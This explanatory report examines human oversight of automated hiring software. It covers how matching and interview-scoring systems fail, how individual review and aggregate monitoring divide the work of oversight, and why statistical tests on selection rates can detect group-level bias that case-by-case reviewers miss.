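# Human oversight of algorithmic hiring: reviewing individual decisions and monitoring aggregate performance

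## What do automated hiring systems do, and how do they go wrong?

A hiring system is software that employers and recruitment agencies use to match, score, rank or reject applicants. This includes software that picks people out of a database for a vacancy they may never have heard of. In human oversight, the employer or agency assigns people, called overseers, to watch the system and intervene when it fails. Overseers can do individual review, which means checking the system's output for one applicant, or aggregate monitoring, which means checking measurements of its outputs over many applicants. Organisations may split this work between several layers of staff. What either kind of checking can achieve depends on what the software does and how it fails.

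### How common the software is

SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations with AI in the HR function, and 27% reported it in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. AI in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees and 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures are rough because SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in the text and 1,722 in the methodology note, the answers are unweighted, and "recruiting" includes scheduling interviews and placing adverts as well as judging applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites earlier SHRM figures of 26% for 2024 and 43% for 2025, so the surveys do not show a steady rise.

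The 27% figure is probably an underestimate for filtering software, since not all of it is called AI. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among those with a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants, and 88% agreed that qualified people are screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly.

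Singapore's national employers' federation polled 1,000 employers in June and July 2026 and collected nearly 3,000 instances of AI use across HR, according to The Business Times' *Nearly half of employers using AI in HR deploy it for recruitment* (2026). In 15% of these instances, the software made decisions without prior human sign-off, and nearly three-quarters of those were routine or high-volume tasks such as CV screening. In another 35%, a person had to approve, reject or override the software's decision.

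### The stages of an application

*Recruitment rewired* (ICO, 2026) reports what more than 30 employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, about their tools between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than most, so the findings could make automated hiring look better than it is.

According to the report's *Key findings* chapter, employers use most of the software early in hiring, before an applicant has met anyone. Many start with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a fixed rule rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. Other tools then score CVs, written applications or interview transcripts, or run games and psychometric tests. Employers use them mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate posts, where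 CVs contain little to judge applicants by. One company in the ICO's examples receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places.

The order of the steps matters, because mistakes carry forward. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of the technical literature, write the process as a chain:

$$q \to \hat{q} \to R_K \to F \to L$$

Here $q$ is the employer's need, and $\hat{q}$ is the structured list of requirements that a person or program derives from it. A search through all available candidates returns a pool $R_K$ of at most $K$ people. Explicit filters, such as location or a licence, reduce the pool to $F$, and a ranking model sorts $F$ to produce the shortlist $L$. The steps after the search can only remove people, so even a flawless ranking model cannot shortlist a qualified candidate whom the search missed.

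Zhao and Wei illustrate the losses with a fictional search for a senior engineer. An unusual job title or a scanning error keeps a qualified person out of the pool. A location that the employer had left open becomes a requirement. If a CV doesn't mention work authorisation, this is recorded as "no" when it should be "unknown".

### How a matching model turns an advert and a CV into a score

A matching model first has to convert two unstructured documents into a form it can compare. A parser extracts job titles, skills and dates from the CV, and another step maps different words for the same skill onto one standard term. Errors can start here and go unnoticed. Zhao and Wei point to tests of CV parsing in which language models returned correctly formatted records with wrong contents.

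The comparison comes next. Older systems count shared words, which makes them easy to inspect but poor with synonyms. Newer ones use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vector of the advert, $\mathbf{v}_a$, and that of the CV, $\mathbf{v}_c$:

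$$s(a,c) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_a \cdot \mathbf{v}_c}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_a \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v}_c \rVert}$$

Developers train the network on past pairs of adverts and CVs, adjusting it until those that were matched get similar vectors and other pairs get dissimilar ones. Many systems then apply hand-written rules, and some pass the top few candidates to a large language model for a second ranking, which takes more computation. One research system that Zhao and Wei describe re-ranks only the top 20.

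Such a score measures resemblance to earlier matches, which does not establish that a candidate can do the job. The training pairs usually come from clicks, applications and recruiters' responses. Zhao and Wei stress that these data do not show whether someone who didn't apply was unsuitable, was uninterested or never saw the advert.

### The Adecco matching tool

The staffing company Adecco uses a tool of this kind. Aequitas, a project that develops methods for finding bias in AI systems, has traced how information moves through it. A client tells Adecco what staff it needs, and a recruiter prepares the job description with an AI tool that standardises the language and removes some gendered wording. The recruiter then looks for candidates on online platforms, through direct approaches and in Adecco's database, where the matching tool ranks people. Recruiters review the list, interview candidates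 and present a selection to the client, who makes the final choice.

The tool extracts features from the CV, compares their meaning with the job profile, adds a rule-based score and sorts the results. One rule, a distance modifier, lowers the score of candidates who live further from the employer. Aequitas identified this as the only directly structural path to discrimination in the process, because it disadvantages people in remote regions regardless of their skills, and that disadvantage may overlap with class or ethnicity. It recommended that Adecco remove or redesign the rule and treat location as a requirement only where the job demonstrably depends on it.

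Recruiters see the final ranking but not the sub-scores behind it, which the designers left out to avoid confusion. So a recruiter who sees a strong-looking candidate in fortieth place cannot tell whether the candidate's skills or address put her there.

Aequitas also examined how wording affects the CV-screening component, which uses a large language model. CVs that followed a conventional template often scored higher than those that didn't, and the model tended to favour neutral or historically male-leaning language. Neutralising gendered words reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. The data were a snapshot (for example, a single day's matches), so the findings cannot show how the tool behaves over time.

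Recruiters introduced bias too, and on some points the software did better than they did. The matching tool ignores career gaps, which are often a proxy for gender, while recruiters often inferred seniority from a candidate's age.

### Interviews, and a system that scores them

Software can also conduct interviews. Zhao and Wei report a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. The experiment took place at one recruitment provider, mostly for entry-level service jobs. Assignment to the AI interviewer led to more job offers, more people starting work and better retention over the first months than assignment to a human. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the experiment doesn't show how well software would judge the answers.

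*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system for judging applicants that is simple enough to trace a fault through every step. Applicants record videos answering interview questions, and a transcription module turns their speech into text. An evaluation module, which the developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but is free to ignore them.

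The known weakness is in the transcription. Poor audio leads to wrong words in the transcript, and to more of them when the applicant's first language is not English. The evaluation module then scores an answer the applicant never gave, which can lower the rating. If the module works from the transcript alone, as the design suggests, it has no audio to help distinguish a transcription error from a bad answer.

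The example leaves open how the developers identified good applicants among those 1,000. They might have used earlier recruiters' ratings or later job performance. If they used the ratings, the system would learn to reproduce those recruiters' preferences, including any unfair ones.

### How a ranked list rejects people

An applicant's score leads to rejection only if it falls below a line that someone has drawn. The line can be an explicit cut-off, such as 60 out of 100, but often it is just the point at which a busy recruiter stops reading. If recruiters at the company with 10,000 applications for 100 places open only the 500 files at the top of the list, they reject the other 9,500 applicants without reviewing them individually.

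The ICO found something similar in practice. Employers told it that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand which candidates went through, and argued that this was meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the ICO's report, describes evidence that often contradicted this. Managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of lower-scoring candidates, and were "rubber-stamping" those scores or, in some cases, not intervening at all.

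This makes it harder to notice when the system underrates an applicant than when it overrates one. An overrated applicant goes on to an interview, where someone may notice the mistake, while an underrated applicant may never come before anyone. In a database search like Adecco's, underrating can be even harder to notice, because a person far down the list may not know there was a vacancy to ask about.

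### Kinds of inadequate output

An inadequate output is one that is inaccurate or unfair, or that rests on input the system cannot handle. The interview-scoring system can produce all of these, sometimes from a single cause. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

The simplest failure is a wrong score for one person. For example, an applicant whose answers merit 75 gets 48 because a fan was running beside her laptop. Scores can also be too high, which Gaube and colleagues count as a fault too.

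Someone has to compare two cases to see that similar people were treated unequally. For example, two applicants might give equivalent answers, but the one using a headset scores 20 points higher than the one using an old phone. Adecco's distance modifier is designed to treat equally qualified candidates differently if they live at different distances from the employer. Whether that is unfair depends on whether distance matters for the job.

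Disparities between groups are measured by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who advance to the next stage. If 120 of 400 native English speakers advance and 18 of 100 other applicants do, the selection rates are 30% and 18%, and dividing the second by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.6. A gap like this does not prove that any score is wrong, since the groups may differ in experience or other job-relevant ways, but in a system with a known transcription problem it is a good reason to investigate.

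Systems also receive input they cannot handle, such as a recording so noisy that most of the transcript is nonsense, or a CV with a layout the parser cannot read. Correcting the score would not solve the problem, because the system had no basis for giving one. Zhao and Wei recommend that systems mark each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, so that missing evidence does not lead to a low score. A system that can only return a number from 0 to 100 cannot record "unknown".

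Any of these faults can lead to a false rejection, in which the system screens out a suitable applicant. Wang and colleagues define a hiring system's error rate as the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects, and they asked job seekers to choose between hypothetical systems with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. These rates were not measured from real products, but they help to show the scale. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are suitable and the system wrongly rejects 20% of them, it loses 200 good candidates. The employer may not notice, because the remaining 800 are more than enough to fill 100 places. If the system rejects 9,000 people in total, only about one in 45 of those rejections is a mistake.

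## Who oversees a hiring system, and at what level?

Nobody is likely to notice a false rejection unless it is someone's job to look for one. An employer can give that job to the manager who uses the scores, a technician who never meets an applicant, a compliance officer, or all three. Gaube and colleagues, who devised the interview-scoring example, offer a framework for dividing the work. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

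### The task layer and the oversight layer

The task layer contains the work the software does or helps with. In the interview example, this means the assessment of applicants, the transcription and evaluation modules, the hiring manager who uses the scores, and the HR department's rules for the process. The oversight layer contains the people who watch this work, along with their goals, their tools, and the time and authority their organisation gives them.

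The two layers are roles, so one person can fill both. The hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite and also checks whether each score is fit to use.

Overseers at every level repeat the same cycle. They monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. Then they monitor again to see what changed. Suppose a warning about poor audio appears on the hiring manager's screen. She judges that a bad transcript could keep the applicant from getting an interview, decides not to trust the score, and watches the video herself. If the problem keeps happening, she can escalate it to someone with other information or powers.

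### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm. Systemic overseers monitor how the system behaves across many cases, and can recalibrate, retrain or redesign it, or change how people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

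In hiring, real-time oversight is a form of individual review, and systemic oversight relies mostly on aggregate monitoring. The match isn't perfect, because individual review can also happen after a decision has taken effect, as when someone re-examines the file of a rejected applicant who complains.

In the interview example, each layer has its own overseer, with different information and powers:

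| Overseer | What they look at | What they can do | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant, and accents or dialects that the system may handle badly | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently | Problems with individual applicants, to the technician and the compliance officer |
| Technician (systemic) | Benchmarks over time, fairness measures, and shifts in the scores of subgroups | Warn the others, or stop the evaluation module | Problems at group level, to the hiring manager and the compliance officer |
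| Compliance officer (compliance) | Problems that the others have reported | Judge whether these are fairness problems, warn the others, stop the module and suggest solutions | Critical fairness problems, to the hiring manager and the technician |

The reporting duties matter because nobody listed in the table sees the whole fault. For example, the hiring manager might find three garbled transcripts in a week, all from applicants with the same accent. She would know what went wrong but not how often it happens. The technician might see that the average score of non-native speakers has dropped from 62 to 55 but not know why. They need each other's information to connect the cause to the scale of the problem.

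The compliance officer depends even more on the other two. In the general framework, compliance overseers monitor the task themselves, but in the hiring example the officer only assesses problems that the hiring manager or the technician has reported.

The hiring manager's warning tool also has a limit. It tracks the word error rate, which is normally calculated as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

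where $S$ is the number of wrong words in the transcript, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of added words and $N$ the number of words the applicant actually said. Calculating this exactly requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new applicant. The tool can therefore only estimate the rate, unless someone transcribes the recording by hand.

### When several people share the responsibility

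All the overseers in the example act at their own discretion. The example sets no error rate at which the hiring manager must ignore a score, and no benchmark value at which the technician must stop the module. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds in the hiring case, they found that responsibility could diffuse across two designated overseers, so that each might leave the problem to the other. They don't name the two, but the technician and the compliance officer are an obvious pair, since both can stop the module and no rule says which of them must. The finding comes from filling in a template, not from watching people at work, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

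If one person catches 70% of faults and a second person with the same ability works independently, together they should catch $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$. But people who know that someone else is checking may not work independently. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews studies in which participants monitored an automated system in a simulated chemical plant and checked its decisions less often when they shared the job with a partner. In one study, the reduction was so large that pairs did not check significantly more decisions than people working alone.

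Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched for rare targets in images, a task modelled on reading mammograms. Some worked second in line and saw marks they believed a partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those working first and 7.6 for those working alone, though the difference from working alone was not statistically significant. In the final part of the experiment, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%. Pairs did about as well in another experiment, where the second person could not see any marks.

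These results apply only partly to hiring, because the participants all did the same check, while the hiring manager and the technician look for different faults. If the manager checks less carefully because she knows the technician is watching the benchmarks, the technician probably won't catch what she misses, since one noisy recording barely changes an average.

Gaube and colleagues suggest clearer roles as a remedy. Zhao and Wei recommend recording, for every stage of hiring, who owns each requirement, who can change a score or filter, who approves external actions, how a candidate can contest data, and what happens when sources disagree. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for checking recruitment systems against the EU's AI Act, including whether the developer, the recruiter or someone else is responsible for oversight.

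### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Employers and regulators often describe oversight as having a "human in the loop". Under the common definitions used in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a person in the loop influences every decision the system makes, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in when needed. People are out of the loop when the system runs without them, for instance because they could not react quickly enough. The paper places the recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, in the loop. They analyse the job advert, can assess a list of recommended candidates, search the CV database themselves and have final responsibility for whom they contact.

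*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a more precise test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made without them, they are in the loop and work like a gate. If the decision goes ahead by default but they could prevent or change it, they are on the loop and work like a switch. For example, a recruiter is a gate if the software sends invitations only after she approves them, and a switch if it sends them after 24 hours unless she objects.

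By this test, a recruiter can be in the loop for invitations but not for rejections. In the interview example, nobody gets an invitation unless the hiring manager acts. But applicants whose files she never opens are rejected by default. She can at most override those rejections, and she is unlikely to do so. Jobindex recruiters view an average of 106 CVs per job, from a database of more than 180,000. No recruiter has confirmed that the other candidates are unsuitable for that job, though most presumably are.

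Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee careful checking, since a manager who clicks "approve" on every score without looking is still in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore treat oversight as an on-the-loop role, in which the overseer monitors the decision process from outside and is prepared to intervene. Someone who both makes and oversees the decisions may lack the distance to notice when the process is going wrong. If an employer cannot avoid combining the two roles, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

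### Before use, before the decision takes effect, and afterwards

Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop oversight by timing. A synchronous overseer can still change the current decision. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs or totals later, and can only change how the system treats future cases. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on the results. For example, an employer might forbid the software to score recordings below a certain audio quality. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing AI, predicts that asynchronous oversight will become more common because it scales better as systems act more autonomously.

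Which applicants a review can protect depends on when decisions take effect, however long the review takes. If the employer holds all rejections until the technician has looked at the week's totals, the technician can still protect that week's applicants. If the software sends rejections immediately, the technician can use the same dashboard to help only later applicants, unless the employer reopens old files.

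The provider, the firm that supplies the system, can also test it before anyone uses it. These tests could reveal a general weakness, such as poor transcription of noisy recordings, but they cannot fully predict what will happen at a particular employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a system trained on one company's data may show bias at another company with different applicants. They add that a CV parser that is unbiased on its own can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Only checks on the whole system in use can find such faults, and by then it has already scored real applicants.

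### Can the hiring manager and the technician do the job?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it
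- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk

The conditions come from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and several people can be responsible for the same risk. On this view, appointing a technician does not relieve the hiring manager of responsibility, and someone without the power or knowledge to act does not become responsible by being given the title of overseer.

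The hiring manager has the causal power to disregard a score, which is probably enough to protect a single applicant whose file she opens, but she cannot repair the transcription module. The technician can stop the evaluation module, but their ability to repair it may depend on who employs them. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that employers cannot inspect the algorithms they buy, while vendors see little of how their tools perform at each employer. Stopping the module is also only a partial solution, because applications keep arriving and someone has to judge them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, a working group on job matching listed an open problem: how to define a "safe state" for a system that does not work in real time.

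**Epistemic access.** The hiring manager can watch the video and knows how to assess applicants, so she is well placed to notice when a good answer got a bad score. Seeing the score first may make this harder, because people tend to notice evidence that fits a number they have already seen. She also can't tell from one file whether a whole group is getting lower scores. This is even harder at Jobindex, where the search interface deliberately hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters have little way to tell whether the recommendations favour men. The technician can see such a pattern if the employer has data on who belongs to which group, but can't tell from the totals alone whether a drop in scores comes from bad transcripts or a change in who is applying.

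**Self-control.** Sterz and colleagues count sustained attention as part of this condition, and both overseers could struggle with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient, and some became bored or tired. One said the format of the answers had prompted a return to old grading habits. The study was small and outside hiring, but a manager with long experience of judging applicants could easily start reassessing every one and run out of time before reaching the scores most likely to be wrong. The technician may lose attention when nothing happens on the dashboard for weeks. Automatic warnings help, but only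 for the benchmarks that someone has thought to include.

**Fitting intentions.** Sterz and colleagues use hiring to illustrate a conflict of roles. An HR manager has to invite only the best candidates but also reduce unfairness, which is only possible by inviting people who appear less suitable. The hiring manager in the interview example has a further conflict, because she answers to her group leader for finishing quickly, and watching videos takes time. The technician has no hiring targets, but one who works for the provider may be reluctant to stop the firm's own product. Making overseers account for their actions could improve their motivation, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire. If the hiring manager has to file a report every time she overrides a score, she may leave some scores unchanged even though she believes they are wrong.

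## Which faults show in one decision, and which only in many?

An overseer can only find faults that leave evidence in the material they review. The hiring manager who opens a file sees one recording, one transcript and one score, while the technician sees averages and selection rates. Some faults leave strong evidence in the file and almost none in the averages, and others do the reverse. The size of this difference can be calculated with signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology.

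### Signal detection theory

Researchers first used the theory to study how people detect physical signals such as faint tones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The "signal" is then an inadequate output, and the overseer decides for each output whether to flag it. There are four possible results:

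| | Overseer flags it | Overseer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is inadequate** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is adequate** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

(A "correct rejection" here means that the overseer rightly raised no alarm. It has nothing to do with rejecting an applicant.)

The simplest version of the theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how much is wrong with it. The impressions from adequate outputs form a bell curve, and those from inadequate outputs form another of the same width, higher on the scale. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centres, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. When $d'$ is 0, the curves coincide and the overseer is guessing. The curves overlap heavily when $d'$ is 1 and hardly at all when it is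 4.

The response criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the overseer flags an output. If $c$ is its distance from the midpoint between the two curves, then

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A neutral criterion has $c = 0$. A higher $c$ means that the overseer wants more evidence, which reduces false alarms but also hits.

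Accuracy alone does not show where an overseer has set the criterion. Suppose two overseers, each with a $d'$ of 1, check equal numbers of adequate and inadequate outputs. The strict one ($c = 0.5$) catches 50% of the faults and wrongly flags 16% of the sound outputs for a second look. The lenient one ($c = -0.5$) catches 84% of the faults but wrongly flags 50% of the sound outputs. Both are right 67% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI tools for overlooking this difference, because they often measure only performance and how far people rely on the tool.

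The third quantity is the base rate, the share of outputs that are inadequate. It does not appear in either formula, but it largely determines how likely a flagged output is to be inadequate. If inadequate outputs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect than inaccuracy

An inaccuracy is fairly easy to detect when the output can be compared with a fact. If an applicant said "I led a team of ten" and the transcript has "I let a team of ten", anyone can confirm the error by playing the recording. A wrong prediction about a rejected applicant can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe how well that person would have done the job.

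Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before a decision can be judged unfair. It might require similar scores for equivalent answers, or similar selection rates across groups. A rejection can be a fault by one standard and acceptable by the other, so flagging it could count as a hit or a false alarm. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical provider that supplies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own benchmark for unfairness, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer would have to accept it. A selection rate describes a group, so even an overseer who accepted the benchmark could not apply it to a single file.

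Even reviewers who agree on a standard can lack the evidence to judge a single case. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why single cases are ambiguous. Observers often can't see how someone from another group would have fared in the same position, and group membership tends to correlate with other things that could explain the decision. An applicant with an accent who scores 55 may have given a weak answer, used a bad microphone or lost points for the accent. To call the score discriminatory, a reviewer has to conclude both that it is too low and that the applicant's group is the reason.

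People can spot biased decisions reasonably well when they know exactly what a fair decision would be. In the first of five online studies by Jakob and colleagues, 247 participants learned how a company awards pay raises. They predicted decisions from employees' scores on three criteria and got feedback until they were right in 18 of 20 consecutive cases. They were not told the rule, which was that an employee deserved a raise if the three scores averaged more than 3.5. They then reviewed 256 close decisions, each shown with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged the ones they suspected of bias. Sixty-four of the decisions broke the rule, always by refusing a raise to a deserving woman or giving one to an undeserving man.

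Average sensitivity was 1.66, with a slightly strict criterion of 0.15. By the formulas above, these values give about 75% hits and 16% false alarms. Two further studies of pay raises found similar sensitivity. But the conditions were favourable. Participants had practised a clear rule and knew of complaints about bias, and a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Someone reviewing interview scores has no such rule and will probably do worse.

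The studies also found that some factors shifted the criterion but had little or no effect on sensitivity. Participants were more likely to flag a refusal than a raise, whether or not the decision was just. In the first study, false alarm rates were roughly 24% for refusals and 11% for raises. Much of this difference seems to have come from generosity, since people who made the pay decisions themselves also leaned towards granting raises.

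Stereotypes had a smaller effect. Participants needed slightly less evidence to flag a decision that refused a woman a raise or gave a man one, even in a study where the panel's errors affected both sexes equally. They were no better at telling just decisions from unjust ones in these cases. If overseers react in the same way, warning them about one kind of discrimination could lead them to flag it more often without making their flags more reliable.

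### A small disadvantage for a whole group

Suppose that 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 equally qualified non-native speakers apply through the interview-scoring system, and that 30% of the native speakers advance but only 24% of the non-native speakers do. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) With equal treatment, about 300 non-native speakers would have advanced instead of 240. So about 60 of the group's 760 rejections, or 8%, are excess.

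A scoring fault could be too small to notice in any one file and still lower a group's selection rate. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, taking 2.7 points off every non-native speaker's score lowers their selection rate from 30% to 24%. A reviewer who watches a candidate's video and thinks the answers merit 58 has no reason to object to a score of 55.

Let's assume that a reviewer nevertheless has some ability to spot the excess rejections, with a $d'$ of 1 and a neutral criterion. The hit rate is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, and the false-alarm rate is 31%. After opening all 760 files, the reviewer would have these results:

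| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess rejections | 41 | 19 | 60 |
| Other rejections | 216 | 484 | 700 |
| Total | 257 | 503 | 760 |

Only 41 of the 257 flags (16%) are right. A better reviewer, as good as the participants in the first pay-raise study and using the same criterion, would raise this only to about 28%. In the study itself, about 60% of the same reviewer's flags would be right, because far more of the decisions were wrong.

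A stricter criterion does not solve the problem either. To minimize total errors, the reviewer with a $d'$ of 1 should flag only about three of the 760 files, which would find one or two of the 60 excess rejections. The neutral criterion is better only if missing an excess rejection is at least about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, because other rejections are about 12 times as common. That view is defensible, since a false alarm takes some of the employer's time and a miss may deprive an applicant of a job. But the employer then has to re-examine 257 files, and a second reviewer would have the same weak evidence.

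The totals give a much clearer answer without anyone opening a file. A two-proportion test compares the gap between the selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. Of all 2,000 applicants, 540 advanced, or 27%, so

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.24}{\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 3.0$$

If the system treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about once in 400 times. (With 100 applicants in each group, the same percentages would give a $z$ of only about 1.)

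Counting the reviewer's flags would tell the employer less about the disparity than it could learn from four numbers. Suppose the reviewer also opens the 700 files of rejected native speakers, none of which are excess rejections, and flags 31% of them, compared with 34% of the rejected non-native speakers' files. The same test on those flags gives a $z$ of about 1.2, which is weak evidence of a disparity even after 1,460 individual reviews.

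The test cannot identify the 60 people or explain the gap. Its result indicates a fault here only because the example assumes equal qualifications. If the technician traced the gap to a fixed deduction of 2.7 points, they could add the points back and see who would have passed the cut-off.

### A large error in a few files

Now suppose that the only fault is in 12 of the 2,000 interviews, where the recordings were so noisy that the transcripts are nonsense. Each of these applicants loses 40 points, which is probably enough to get them rejected.

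A fault that lowers the scores of 12 out of 2,000 applicants by 40 points each barely changes the totals. The average score falls by $12 \times 40 / 2000 = 0.24$ points. With a standard deviation of 15, the average of 2,000 scores has a standard error of 0.34 points, so a technician monitoring it couldn't distinguish this fall from chance variation. Even if all 12 applicants would otherwise have advanced, the overall selection rate would drop by only 0.6 percentage points, which is also within the normal range.

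A check on each transcript finds them easily, because nonsense looks very different from a normal answer. With a $d'$ of 4 and a neutral criterion, the check would catch nearly all 12 and raise about 45 false alarms among the other 1,988 files. Only about a fifth of the flags would be right, hardly better than in the first example. But the hiring manager could settle each one by playing a minute or two of the recording, so the whole job would take less than two hours. She could not do this for the 257 flags in the first example, because the recordings contain no clear evidence either way.

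Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: overseers must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. More training might help a hiring manager notice and interpret what is in an applicant's file, but the file doesn't include the selection rates of two groups, so the first condition would still be unmet.

Some faults fall between the two examples. If 40 of the 2,000 applicants speak an uncommon dialect and lose 10 points each, the overall average falls by only 0.2 points, and a 10-point error in one file is easy to mistake for a difference of opinion. But the average for those 40 people would be about four standard errors too low, so the technician can find the fault if someone has thought to count the dialect's speakers separately.

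### Can people notice a pattern by going through cases?

A reviewer who sees hundreds of files might develop a sense of the totals without calculating them. The pay-raise studies suggest that people do this to some extent, but unreliably. In one version, the panel gave raises to 75% of the men and 25% of the women, though equal numbers of each deserved them. Another version reversed these figures. Counting the 256 decisions would have revealed either pattern beyond reasonable doubt ($z = 8$).

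Jakob and colleagues had participants rate the panel's gender bias afterwards on a scale from 0 (against men) to 4 (against women), where 2 meant no systematic bias. The average was 3.01 when the panel favoured men and 1.62 when it favoured women, so participants noticed the direction both times. Because the two patterns were mirror images, accurate observers should have placed them equally far from 2, but the unexpected bias, against men, moved the ratings less than half as far as the expected one. When the errors fell equally on men and women, the average was 2.24, slightly towards bias against women.

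Another version kept the imbalance but replaced the pay raises with assignments to two equally respected departments. Participants then barely noticed which errors happened to men and which to women. People seem to notice a pattern more easily when they already expect something like it. That would be a serious weakness in hiring, where a faulty system can disadvantage people for reasons nobody anticipated, such as the layout of their CVs.

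*Cognitive limitations and affirmative action* (Cordova, 1992) compared how people perceive discrimination in aggregate and sequential data. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (Rutte et al., 1994) gave participants the qualifications and salaries of women and men in 10 departments of a hypothetical company, where one sex earned too little for its qualifications. Participants rated how fair the salaries were and recalled the average qualifications of each sex.

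Participants easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to detect when the better-qualified sex earned more, but by the wrong amount. For example, suppose women in one department average 7 points for qualifications and earn $50,000, while men average 6 points and earn $52,000. A reader can see the problem from one line of the table. If the women earn $51,000 and the men $50,000, the reader can see the problem only by learning that other departments pay $5,000 more for each extra point, which would make the women's pay $4,000 too low. Participants also judged the discrimination as more unfair when it disadvantaged women than when it disadvantaged men.

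*Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers* (Rutte and Messick, 1996) reports two later experiments with the same kind of material. Both the amount of information and its format influenced how fair people thought the salaries were. Men's and women's judgements also differed.

The 2.7-point deduction is hard to see in individual decisions. It doesn't change the ranking among non-native speakers, and it changes their order relative to native speakers only when the applicants were otherwise nearly equal. A reviewer who compares two files will therefore rarely find a clearly better applicant ranked below a clearly worse one.

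### Seeing only the accepted or only the rejected

Totals can mislead people too. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments in which participants learned the make-up of a pool of candidates and that a decision-maker had accepted half of them. Some participants then saw the make-up of the accepted candidates, and others saw that of the rejected candidates. Both groups of participants had the same information, because each make-up can be worked out from the other.

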